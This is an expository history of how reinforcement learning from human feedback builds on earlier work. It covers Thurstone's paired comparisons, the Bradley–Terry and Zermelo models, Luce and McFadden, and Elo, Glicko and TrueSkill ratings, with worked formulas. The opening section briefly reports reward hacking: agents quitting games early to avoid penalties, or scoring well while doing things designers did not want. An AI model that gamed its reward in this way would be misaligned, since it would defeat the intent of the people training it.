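# Psychometric, Robotics and Recommender-System Origins of Learning from Human Preference Comparisons

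## The parts of a reward model trained on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems toward goals that people can recognize but struggle to write down. People look at two things a system has done and say which is better. A neural network, called the reward model, learns to predict those judgments and outputs its prediction as a score. Further training then changes the system so that its behavior scores well. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and developers of leading language models have used it widely since.

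Researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind gave the method roughly its present form in 2017 as part of their work on AI safety. Psychologists had been turning choices into scores since the 1920s, later joined by statisticians, chess organizers, examiners, search companies and roboticists. We need to identify the method's parts to judge whether the safety researchers added ideas of their own or mostly assembled existing ones at a larger scale.

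### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the agent, which means it is the part that acts. At each moment it measures the state of its surroundings, such as a room temperature of 65°F, and takes an action by turning the heater on or off. It then receives a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

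At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. The programmer wrote only the reward, but over many trials the learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely, until the policy settles on a rule like "on below 70, off otherwise".

This works because a thermometer measures nearly everything the owner of the room cares about. Most tasks have no such instrument. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The robot's reward has to be computed from its sensor readings, and it is not clear which function of camera pixels and joint angles would measure whether the table is clean. A designer can use a simple stand-in, but then risks reward hacking, in which the robot scores highly on the reward by doing something the designer did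 not want. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

A backflip shows how awkward the stand-ins can get. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a reward function that staff took two hours to write for a simulated one-legged robot. In words, it comes to:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward drift)

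The robot flipped, but its reward formula has no term for landing upright, and the weights seem to have come from tinkering. A second robot flipped more elegantly after learning from about 900 human choices between video clips. Making those choices took less than an hour.

With a helpful answer, even two hours of tinkering would not get far. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and put the results side by side. No answer key says which is better. (Where a key does exist, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers now often skip human judgment and reward the correct answer directly.)

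Demonstration is another way around the problem. An algorithm can copy a person's behavior or infer from it the reward the person seems to be pursuing (inverse reinforcement learning). Neither method helps much when nobody can perform the task, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human's. Kaufmann and colleagues add that inverse reinforcement learning struggles to outperform the demonstrator. Judging is easier for people than demonstrating. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it.

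A reward model spares a person from having to watch and reward everything the agent does. Reinforcement learning with large neural networks can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and the backflipping robot accumulated about 70 hours. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reports that a person had to review around 0.1% of the behavior, and the reward model supplies the rewards for the rest.

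### The method in order

A language model's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to answer questions in a conversational format by imitating examples.

Developers first collect pairwise comparisons. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Sometimes the person also rates how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers normally use only which answer was preferred.

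Next they fit the reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and an answer y. Training pushes the number up for chosen answers and down for rejected ones by minimizing, over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model of choice from 1952. If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, it assigns the person's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13, so the correction to the model is much larger. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. After training on enough pairs, the network can score answers that nobody has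 compared.

Finally, the developers train the policy against the reward model. The model answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Because a reward model only approximates what people prefer, a policy optimized without this penalty tends to produce text that scores well but reads badly. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model but leaves it less room to increase the reward.

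The steps are the same for robots and video games, but the items differ. Christiano and colleagues showed people trajectory segments, which were clips one to two seconds long, and scored each clip by summing the predicted rewards at each moment in it. They described the method as learning from human preferences and did not call it RLHF, a name that Kaufmann and colleagues date to 2021 and 2022. Kaufmann and colleagues count the 2017 paper among work on "preference-based reinforcement learning", an older line of research that trains agents from preferences instead of numeric rewards. They also use RLHF more broadly, for any training in which human feedback defines an agent's objective. The narrower sense, fitting a reward model to human judgments and then training a policy to score well on it, is more useful for tracing the method's ancestry.

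### Eight parts to look for

The method of 2017 breaks down into eight parts, and earlier work can have some without the others.

1. Judgments in the form of comparisons. A person says which of two items is better. Stars, marks out of ten and other absolute ratings do not count.
2. A probabilistic model of choice. A formula links the items' latent scores, which nobody observes directly, to the chance that a person picks one over the other. It lets people contradict themselves now and then without wrecking the scale.
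3. A learned scoring function that generalizes. The score depends on features of the item, so a new item gets one immediately. An ordinary chess rating fails here, because it belongs to a particular player and a newcomer has to play some games first.
4. A policy optimized against the score. Something acts, and training changes how it acts so as to raise the score. A ranked list of school essays, however accurate, stops short of this.
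5. Active query selection. The system chooses comparisons for what the answers will teach. Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models and asked people about the clips on which those models disagreed most, though on some tasks this did worse than picking at random.
6. Feedback gathered while the policy learns. As a policy improves it gets into situations that the early comparisons never covered, and the reward model has to guess. When human feedback stopped early in the video game Pong, Leike and colleagues saw an agent settle into hitting the ball back and forth forever.
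7. Real, non-expert judges. Many experiments replace the person with a program that always prefers the option with the higher true reward. The 2017 team did hire contractors and gave them a description of one or two sentences per task, but the famous backflip would fail this test: the paper's authors judged those clips themselves.
8. Deep networks at scale. Both the policy and the reward model are large neural networks that work from raw material such as pixels or text, where earlier systems needed a researcher to choose the relevant features by hand.

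Kaufmann and colleagues use similar criteria to select papers for their survey. They require a reward model, human feedback as the only source of the goal, interaction during learning, and an agent that does not have to wait for the person. These criteria are too loose for a history of comparisons because they admit absolute ratings, so the form of the judgment and the model of choice have separate entries here.

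Two of the eight parts, real judges and large networks, are closer to conditions under which somebody ran the method than to ideas, and a reader who thinks only ideas can be new might exclude them. Excluding them would greatly change how much of the work counts as new, because Christiano and colleagues described their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning and learning much more complex behaviors. In its announcement, OpenAI likewise acknowledged that others had explored machine learning with human feedback before. These statements don't settle how new the work was, since authors can undersell their work and getting old parts to work together may take some invention.

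### Borrowing and resemblance

Two methods can share a part through borrowing, meaning that the later researchers took it from the earlier ones and left a record, such as a citation attached to that part or a reused algorithm. The shared part can also be a resemblance, meaning that the two methods have the same mathematical form and somebody noticed this afterwards.

Christiano and colleagues provide examples of both. They credit earlier work directly when they write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach as" two papers by Riad Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of eliciting feedback closely follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. In a single paragraph, they also write that their choice formula "follows" the Bradley–Terry model, is a special case of a choice rule from mathematical psychology, and is "analogous to" the Elo ratings of chess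 players. Only the first of these is a claim about where the formula came from. The second is a mathematical fact, and the third helps readers who know chess.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the RLHF reward model is a binary logit, a standard economic model of choice between two options. The match is exact, but it isn't evidence that anyone at OpenAI or DeepMind took the model from economics.

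Resemblance is weak evidence of influence because people facing similar problems tend to find similar solutions. Anyone who wants to turn inconsistent choices into numbers needs a function that rises from 0 to 1 as the gap between two scores widens, and only a few such functions are convenient to work with. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Akrour's group and a group around Weiwei Cheng independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. If one of their papers had come out five years later, readers would probably have assumed it was based on the other.

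Citations can also mislead. The 2017 paper names ten earlier works in one sentence about learning from ratings and rankings, but such a list shows at most an awareness of those works. A missing citation doesn't prove independence either, because ideas also spread through textbooks and conversation. A citation is useful evidence of influence when it is tied to a particular part of the reward model.

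Existing histories stress other roots. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick begin *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, a French textbook that advised weighing a good or an evil by its probability. They then cover Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which a single numerical function can represent any preferences that obey a few axioms. Their other main root is control theory, especially Richard Bellman's method from the 1950s for calculating future reward step by step. Lambert's book keeps both roots and adds deep learning as a third. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick wrote the 2023 paper to expose assumptions that RLHF inherited, such as the idea that one number can represent what a person wants. Conceptual links are enough for that purpose, though their timeline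 does mark continuous technical development separately from "motivations and conceptual links".

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues cites Arpad Elo, two mathematical psychologists, and Bradley and Terry, but not Bellman or von Neumann and Morgenstern. Bellman's work still influenced the project through the reinforcement learning algorithms the team used, so control theory is a real but indirect ancestor. Utility theory looks more like a justification for using a single score than the team's source for the idea. Inverse reinforcement learning is also closely related, though Lambert and colleagues remark that RLHF papers seldom mention it. Christiano and colleagues did cite it, as an alternative that would not work for behaviors people find hard to demonstrate.

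The list also omits the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone, whose work is harder to dismiss as distant philosophy. He published a statistical model of paired choice in 1927, 25 years before Bradley and Terry published theirs.

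## Thurstone, Bradley and Terry on turning choices into a scale

The German physicist Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics in 1860 to find out how sensations depend on physical quantities. In a typical experiment, someone lifts two weights and says which is heavier. The physiologist Ernst Weber had already found that the smallest difference people notice is a roughly constant fraction of the weight, so someone who can just tell 100 grams from 103 can just tell 200 from 206. Fechner used this just noticeable difference as his unit of sensation.

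An experimenter can check a person's judgment of which of two weights is heavier, but not of which of two crimes is more serious, because seriousness has no physical unit. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* (1927), Thurstone, of the University of Chicago, argued that a scale can be built without correct answers, using only the proportion of judgments that go each way.

In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, published the same year, Thurstone tried this on 266 students. He paired 19 offenses, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 possible ways and asked the students to underline the more serious one in each pair, guessing if they had to. Suppose 90% of them think crime A is worse than crime B, but only 55% think B is worse than C. Then A and B should be much further apart on a scale of seriousness than B and C. To turn such percentages into distances, Thurstone needed a theory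 of why people disagree.

### Thurstone's law

Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on different days may prefer a different one each time. Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) explains this by supposing that an item makes a slightly different impression every time a person looks at it. Thurstone called this impression a "discriminal process", a deliberately vague name that left open whether it was mental, neural, chemical or electrical. The spread of an item's impressions is its "discriminal dispersion".

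The law follows in a few steps.

1. Item A makes an impression a, which varies along a normal curve around a typical value S_A with standard deviation σ_A. Item B makes an impression b, with typical value S_B and standard deviation σ_B.
2. The person prefers A whenever a − b is positive.
3. The difference between two such impressions also follows a normal curve. Its mean is S_A − S_B and its variance is σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B, where r is the correlation between the two impressions. (A judge in a generous mood may think better of both samples, which makes r positive.)
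4. The chance of preferring A is therefore the share of this curve above zero.
5. Working backwards, a table of the normal curve converts the observed proportion into x, a number of standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives x = 0, and 84% gives about 1.

The result is

S_A − S_B = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

In this form the law has too many unknowns, since every new pair could bring its own correlation. Thurstone described five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Case I holds r constant for a single judge who compares each pair many times, and then five items are enough to solve the equations. Case II applies the same formula to a group in which each person judges each pair once. Case III sets r to zero. Case IV also assumes that the dispersions are not very different, which makes the equations linear and saved a good deal of arithmetic in 1927. Case V makes all the dispersions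 equal, and with that common dispersion as the unit the law shrinks to

S_A − S_B = 1.4142 × x

Here 1.4142 is √2, because the difference between two equally noisy impressions has twice the variance of one of them.

Thurstone thought Case V good enough for "rather coarse scaling" but warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927) gives an example of the error this assumption can cause. People prefer specimen B to A 71% of the time, and C to B 71% of the time, so Case V would space the three evenly. But if B's dispersion is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's, the true gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Noisier items have to be further apart to produce the same amount of agreement.

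For a single judge, Thurstone treated the normal curve as part of the definition of the scale. He would adjust the scale's spacing until the judge's impressions of an item formed a normal curve. This could still fail, because the same spacing has to work for every item. For a group of judges, he admitted that normality was an assumption, but thought it safe as long as prejudices did not divide them into opposing sides.

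For the crimes, Thurstone first assumed equal spreads to place the offenses on the scale, then estimated a separate spread for each and checked the results against the students' answers. Seduction (at the time a criminal offense) had a scale value of 2.273 and a spread of 0.438, and forgery had 1.562 and 0.613. The gap of 0.711, divided by the spread of the difference, √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.753, is 0.94 standard deviations, which means that 83% of the students should have called seduction worse. The actual figure was 82%. Some other predictions missed by 8 or 9 percentage points. Thurstone had fitted the scale to these same answers, so the check tested its consistency, not its ability to predict new answers. Still, the scale could have failed in many places, because the values and spreads for 19 offenses had to fit 171 percentages.

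The scale did not always match the direct vote. 56% of the students thought homicide worse than rape, but rape ranked worst on the scale once comparisons with the other 17 offenses were included. Thurstone suggested that this discrepancy might be noise.

The study already had two of the eight parts of the 2017 method, comparisons and a probabilistic model of choice, and its judges were ordinary students. It had no scoring function that generalizes to new items, so scoring a twentieth offense would have required new comparisons involving that offense.

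### Chess players and roast pork

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose axioms underlie modern set theory, came to the subject through chess. Organizers ranked players by games won, which is fair when everyone plays everyone else equally often. Zermelo (1929), whose paper appeared in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), observed that this breaks down when a tournament stops early and some players have played more games than others. He gave each player a positive strength u and assumed that

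P(A beats B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B)

In Zermelo's model, a player with three times an opponent's strength wins three games out of four. Zermelo estimated players' strengths by finding the values that made the actual results most probable, a method now called maximum likelihood. He tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. The winner, former world champion Emanuel Lasker, was also a mathematician and wrote to thank him.

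Hardly anyone else noticed the paper. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928* (he dates the paper a year earlier than the journal does), found no citation of it in the paired-comparison literature before 1955. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, say that statisticians learned of it only in the mid-1960s, when the mathematicians John Moon and Leo Moser pointed it out. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the same formula in 1952, with nearly the same method of calculation, and by the mid-1960s it carried their names.

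Bradley and Terry were interested in testing food, although a Stanford University textbook on machine learning from human preferences says the Bradley–Terry model was "introduced in 1952 for ranking chess players", which was Zermelo's problem. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, presented the model to horticulturists as a tool for tasting panels. He worked at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station on a contract with the US Bureau of Agricultural Economics, and his reports to the bureau with Terry were about "sensory difference testing". Their 1952 paper included a small example in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs raised on three diets. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, later traced his interest to sensory testing too, where judges tire quickly and do better with a few samples at a time.

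The wording of the 1952 paper fits this account. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000) quotes a passage in which Bradley and Terry recommend taking logarithms of the ratings to compare "experimental treatments", the statistical term for whatever an experiment compares. The later writer added the chess players that appear in square brackets in the quotation.

Taking logarithms gives the formula its modern look. If s = log u, then

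P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)) = σ(s_A − s_B)

This is the logistic function of a difference between latent scores, as in a reward model.

The practice of comparing items in pairs came from psychology, but Bradley and Terry seem to have invented their formula separately from Thurstone's model. They certainly knew of Thurstone's work, and Bradley described paired comparison as a method that psychologists had long used. However, he recalled in 1982 that he and Terry had reached the formula by extending the simple case of two items, where each item's "worth" is its chance of winning. In 1953, a year after the formula was published, he wrote that the two models were apparently different but might be related. He showed that replacing the normal curve for the difference between two items in Thurstone's model with the very similar logistic curve produces the Bradley–Terry formula, and he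 thanked the statistician R. A. Fisher for a suggestion on this point.

### From wins to scores

The likelihood of a set of results is the probability that the model gives to all of them together. If i beat j on a_ij occasions, it is

L = product over all pairs of σ(s_i − s_j)^a_ij × σ(s_j − s_i)^a_ji

The best scores maximize L. With these scores, each item's predicted total of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual total. A computer can find the scores by starting with equal strengths and adjusting them repeatedly until the predicted and actual totals match.

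Bradley's 1982 chapter works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons. The second version won 205 times and the others 66, 56 and 45 times. After about ten rounds of adjustment, the strengths of the four versions settle at 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, in order. Nobody had compared the third version with the fourth, but the model predicts that the third would win 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143), or 62% of the time.

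A reward model's loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of one factor in L, so minimizing the total loss over all comparisons maximizes L. Bradley and Terry fitted a separate number for each product, whereas a reward model computes the number from the text of an answer.

### One example in both models

Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 8 of 10, and nobody has compared A with C. Both models predict how often A would beat C by turning the two percentages into distances, adding the distances, and turning the sum back into a percentage.

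| Step | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone, Case V |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, 70% | log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.847 | x = 0.524, so the distance is 1.4142 × 0.524 = 0.742 |
| B over C, 80% | log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386 | x = 0.842, so the distance is 1.4142 × 0.842 = 1.190 |
| A to C | 0.847 + 1.386 = 2.234 | 0.742 + 1.190 = 1.932 |
| Back to a percentage | 1 / (1 + e^−2.234) = 90.3% | 1.932 / 1.4142 = 1.366 standard deviations, or 91.4% |

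The Bradley–Terry answer is quicker to calculate with odds. The odds of choosing A over B are 7 to 3, and the odds of choosing B over C are 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 28 to 3 for choosing A over C, which is a probability of 28/31, or 90.3%.

The distances in the two columns are in different units, so only the percentages are comparable. Telling 90.3% from 91.4% reliably would take more than 5,000 comparisons of A with C, even if the original 70% and 80% were exact. With ten comparisons each, the standard error of the 70% alone is about 14 points. Bradley reports that the models gave very similar results on real data too, and mentions a 1958 test with typewriter carbon papers. Goodness of fit is therefore seldom a reason to choose one model over the other.

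### Reasons for the logistic curve

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways of deriving the Bradley–Terry model. One of them, from the statistician I. J. Good in 1955, starts with the shortcut in the example. If the odds of A against C must always equal the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C, the model has to be Bradley–Terry. A result from 1963 gives a more practical reason to use it. This is the only model of its kind in which an item's total number of wins contains all the information in the results about its strength, given which items were compared with which.

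The psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whom Christiano and colleagues cite in the 2017 paper, started from choices among any number of options. Luce's choice axiom of 1959 requires that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is available. Say diners choose fish 50% of the time, pasta 30% and steak 20%. When the steak runs out, the fish must go to 50/80 = 62.5% and the pasta to 37.5%, which keeps the odds at 5 to 3. Written out, for a smaller menu S drawn from the full menu T,

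P(i from S) = P(i from T) / sum over all k in S of P(k from T)

If S contains only two options, and their strengths are their shares of the full menu, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The axiom fails when two options are near copies. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus on the same route. Most people would expect the car to stay at 50% and the two buses to split the rest. But the axiom requires the car and the blue bus to remain equally likely, so if the two buses are equally attractive, each option gets a third.

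The economist Daniel McFadden reached the same formula through random utility. *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) models how people choose among a few distinct options, such as ways of getting to work. Each option has a utility, U = s + ε, and the person takes the one with the highest U. The researcher can estimate s but sees ε only as noise. Thurstone's theory has the same structure, but he attributed the noise to the judge, while an economist can attribute it to everything the researcher didn't measure.

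McFadden's noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance that ε is below t is exp(−e^−t). To see where the logistic function comes from, let d = s_A − s_B and suppose that A's noise happens to be t. Then A wins if B's noise is below t + d, which has probability exp(−e^−(t+d)). Averaging over all values of t and writing v for e^−t gives

P(A beats B) = ∫₀^∞ e^−v(1 + e^−d) dv = 1 / (1 + e^−d) = σ(d)

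Rodríguez gives the same result in his lecture notes: the difference between two independent Gumbel variables is logistic. According to the University of Chicago course handout *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), McFadden showed in 1974 that, conversely, Luce's axiom and one technical condition together imply Gumbel noise, which the handout calls by an older name, Weibull.

A normal curve arises when many small independent influences add up, and a Gumbel curve arises when only the largest of many influences matters. Either could be given a psychological explanation, but models based on the two curves make nearly the same predictions, so a good fit is poor evidence for either explanation.

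### What comparisons cannot settle

A scale built from choices has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every latent score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the predictions, unchanged. Researchers have to set the zero by convention. Thurstone put it at vagrancy, the least serious offense on his scale. Zermelo made the strengths in his chess example add up to 100, and many statisticians now make the scores add up to zero. The unit is also a convention, since it depends on how much noise the model assumes.

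Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that reward models have the same limitation. It goes a little further for language models, because people normally compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the scores of all answers to one prompt and subtracting 5 from the scores of all answers to another would not change the loss. If a poem scores 3 and an answer to a tax question scores 2, that is therefore no evidence that the poem is the better answer.

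Items also have to be linked by comparisons. If one group of chess players plays only in London and another only in Moscow, their results can't show how the groups compare. One traveling player would link them, but this isn't enough if the traveler comes from London and beats everyone in Moscow, because moving the groups further apart on the scale would always make the results more probable under the model.

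In the simplest case, one item always wins and its score has no finite estimate. Suppose A beats B ten times out of ten. The model gives this result a probability of 93.5% if their scores differ by 5, and 99.95% if they differ by 10. A larger gap always fits better. Thurstone's law has the same problem, because the normal curve never reaches 100%. Bradley noted in 1953 that when strengths must add up to 1, the unbeaten item gets a strength of 1 and the rest get zero, which hides any differences among the rest. He proposed setting the winner aside and rating the others separately.

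The mathematician Lester Ford gave the general condition for ratings to exist in 1957. However the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. Zermelo had gone further in 1929, showing how to split a tournament that fails this condition into smaller ones that can each have ratings. Glickman describes a modern way around the problem, which is to start with a rough expectation of how strong players usually are and revise it using the results. An unbeaten player then gets a high but finite score.

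### Testing whether a scale fits

The fitting procedure will produce scores for any set of results that meets Ford's condition, even if no scale fits those results well. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, with equally many comparisons of each pair. All three have the same number of wins, so the model gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, although the actual rate is 70%.

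A single circle can easily arise by chance. If three items are equally good and a judge guesses once on each pair, one set of answers in four will be circular. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting a judge's circular triads as a measure of consistency. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such circles should run equally often in both directions, so a tendency towards one direction counts against the model. In the earlier example, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.097, or 5.4%, and the chance of the opposite circle is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.903, also 5.4%.

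Bradley's 1954 test compares the Bradley–Terry model with one that gives every pair its own probability and therefore fits the data perfectly. In a taste test of four products, people had compared five of the six pairs, so the second model has five free numbers. The Bradley–Terry model has three, one fewer than the number of products, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The test statistic was 2.02 with two degrees of freedom. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, chance would produce a larger value about a third of the time. Bradley found that the model usually fitted food and consumer data. When it didn't, one of the products often had some characteristic that the others lacked, and judges may have reacted to that instead.

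A related test checks whether different judges share a scale. The pork tasters did not. The first chose meat from the first diet in 1 of 10 comparisons, and the second chose it in 7 of 10. If they shared a scale, chance would produce this much disagreement less than 2% of the time. Pooling their answers makes the three diets look about equally good.

Bradley's tests depend on large-sample approximations, which are less trustworthy when each pair has only a few comparisons. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a test with guarantees for a whole family of models in which

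P(i beats j) = F(w_i − w_j)

The w are latent scores, and F is a rising curve that the researcher picks in advance. Using the cumulative normal curve gives Thurstone's Case V, and using the logistic curve gives Bradley–Terry. The test finds the scores that fit best under that curve, averages the distance between observed and predicted proportions over all pairs, and rejects the model if the average is too large. Systematic cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, can cause a rejection. So can home advantage in sports, because A's chance of beating B then depends on where they play.

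Makur and Singh also calculated the smallest misfit that any test could detect. With n items and k comparisons of each pair, it is proportional to 1/√(nk), so detecting a misfit half as large takes four times as many comparisons of each pair or four times as many items. Their guarantees require that comparisons link all the items and that no item is nearly certain to beat another.

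## Elo ratings and updating scores one game at a time

Bradley and Terry's method starts from a complete table of results. A chess federation never has one, because its members keep playing, improving and quitting. In 1959 the United States Chess Federation put Arpad Elo, a physics professor who won the Wisconsin championship eight times, in charge of repairing its rating system.

Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, points out that under the federation's old system a strong player could win every game and still lose points. The main formula took the average rating of a player's opponents, added 50 points for each win and subtracted 50 for each loss. Five wins against opponents averaging 1600 therefore counted as a performance of 1850. If the player was rated 2000, the federation averaged that 1850 with three earlier performances of 2000, and the player's rating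 dropped to about 1960. The federation switched to Elo's system in 1960, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) followed in 1970.

### The formula and the update

Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. This is Thurstone's Case V with chess players in place of crimes. The American federation and FIDE later programmed their computers with the logistic curve instead, which gives player A an expected score of

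E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The expected score is the chance of winning, with a draw counted as half a win. The two curves agree that a 200-point advantage is worth 76%, and at 400 points they differ by only about one percentage point.

After the game, each player's rating changes by

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

Suppose a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1400. Their expected scores are 0.76 and 0.24. If K is 20 and the weaker player wins, that player gains 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points, and the favorite loses the same amount. The ratings are now 1584.8 and 1415.2, so the favorite's expected score in a rematch falls to 0.73. If the favorite had won, they would have gained only 4.8 points, and the weaker player would have lost 4.8. A favorite who wins 76% of the time gains 4.8 points in about three games out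 of four and loses 15.2 in the others, so the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

K determines how quickly old results lose influence on a rating. In Elo's derivation, it equals 800 divided by the number of games that the old rating is supposed to represent. The American federation's K of 32 corresponds to 25 games, and FIDE's K of 10 corresponds to 80 games.

Elo could also refit all the ratings together, as he did for Paul Morphy and eight other nineteenth-century masters using 342 games. A computer program for the same job produced FIDE's first international list. But the American federation had some 50,000 members, many of whom played in weekend tournaments. Elo's update needs only the current ratings and the latest scores, so players could check their new ratings with a pencil. It also gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for people whose play changes. Elo applied it after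 each tournament, adding up the differences between actual and expected scores, but the same formula can be used after every game.

### A gradient step on the Bradley–Terry model

Let y be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins, and let p = σ(s_A − s_B) be the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins. The log-likelihood of the game is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Its slope with respect to s_A is y − p, and with respect to s_B it is −(y − p). To make the observed result more probable, we move each score a small step in the direction of its slope:

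s_A ← s_A + η(y − p)
s_B ← s_B − η(y − p)

This is Elo's update in different units. Elo points are Bradley–Terry scores multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so a K of 20 corresponds to a step size η of 0.115. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor, 2024) describes Elo as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. Stochastic gradient descent, which is also the standard way to train neural networks, improves a model in small steps, each using one example or a small batch of examples.

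Elo's rule was an early online method for learning latent scores, but he presented it as a way to average new performances into an old rating. Others later noticed that it resembles gradient descent. For his original version, which used the normal curve, the match is not exact. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that a true gradient step has an extra factor that depends on the rating gap between the players. This factor is about 27% larger at a gap of 400 points than for equal players.

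It is harder to determine how much Elo drew on the statisticians. The index of his book omits Thurstone, Bradley, Terry and Zermelo but lists I. J. Good, whose 1955 paper Elo cites for the rule that odds multiply, which he uses to derive the logistic version. He also cites other papers on paired comparison but says they stop short of a practical rating system. Two Australians, György Karoly and Roger Cook, developed a system on the same principles for the New South Wales Chess Association at almost the same time, and Elo says they did so independently.

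### Uncertainty and teams

An Elo rating of 1500 could be based on ten games or a thousand. Glickman (2000), in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*, says the system's fundamental weakness is that it treats all ratings as equally precise. His Glicko system, from the mid-1990s, gives each player a second number, the ratings deviation, which measures how uncertain the rating is. If a player has a large deviation, their rating typically changes a lot after a result, while their opponents' ratings change less, since beating someone of unknown strength is weak evidence.

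Online video games needed ratings that could handle teams and matches with many players. *TrueSkill*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, describes the system Microsoft built for Xbox Live. It represents the plausible range of each player's skill as a normal distribution. It models a team's performance as the sum of its members' performances, and a draw as a difference in performance too small to decide the match. After each match, it updates the distribution for every participant using Bayes' rule, with an approximation to keep the calculation fast.

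TrueSkill gives a newcomer a mean skill of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3. If one newcomer beats another in a game without draws, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. Between two equally skilled veterans with standard deviations of 1, the same result would move each mean by only 0.13. The leaderboard shows the mean minus three standard deviations, so newcomers start at zero and have to earn a higher score through their results.

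On data from a test version of the game Halo 2, TrueSkill predicted results only slightly better than Elo overall. It got 32.4% of one-on-one games wrong, compared with 33.2% for Elo, and did slightly worse than Elo on small-team games. The gap was much wider when each system predicted the games that the other system rated as most even. On those games, TrueSkill got 30.8% of one-on-one results wrong and Elo got 40.6% wrong.

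Herbrich and colleagues also noticed that the system gets the most information from the fairest matches, because their results are the hardest to predict. Pairing players for fair matches resembles active query selection, although its main purpose was to keep games enjoyable.

### Order, drift and styles of play

Because the update gives more weight to recent games, their order matters. Suppose two players both start at 1500 and play 20 games with K at 20. If A wins the first ten and B wins the last ten, A finishes 68 points below B, although each won half the games. If B wins the first ten and A wins the last ten, A finishes 68 points above B. A Bradley–Terry fit would rate them equal in both cases. The Elo ratings may be more useful if B was improving, but if neither player changed, the 68-point gap is noise.

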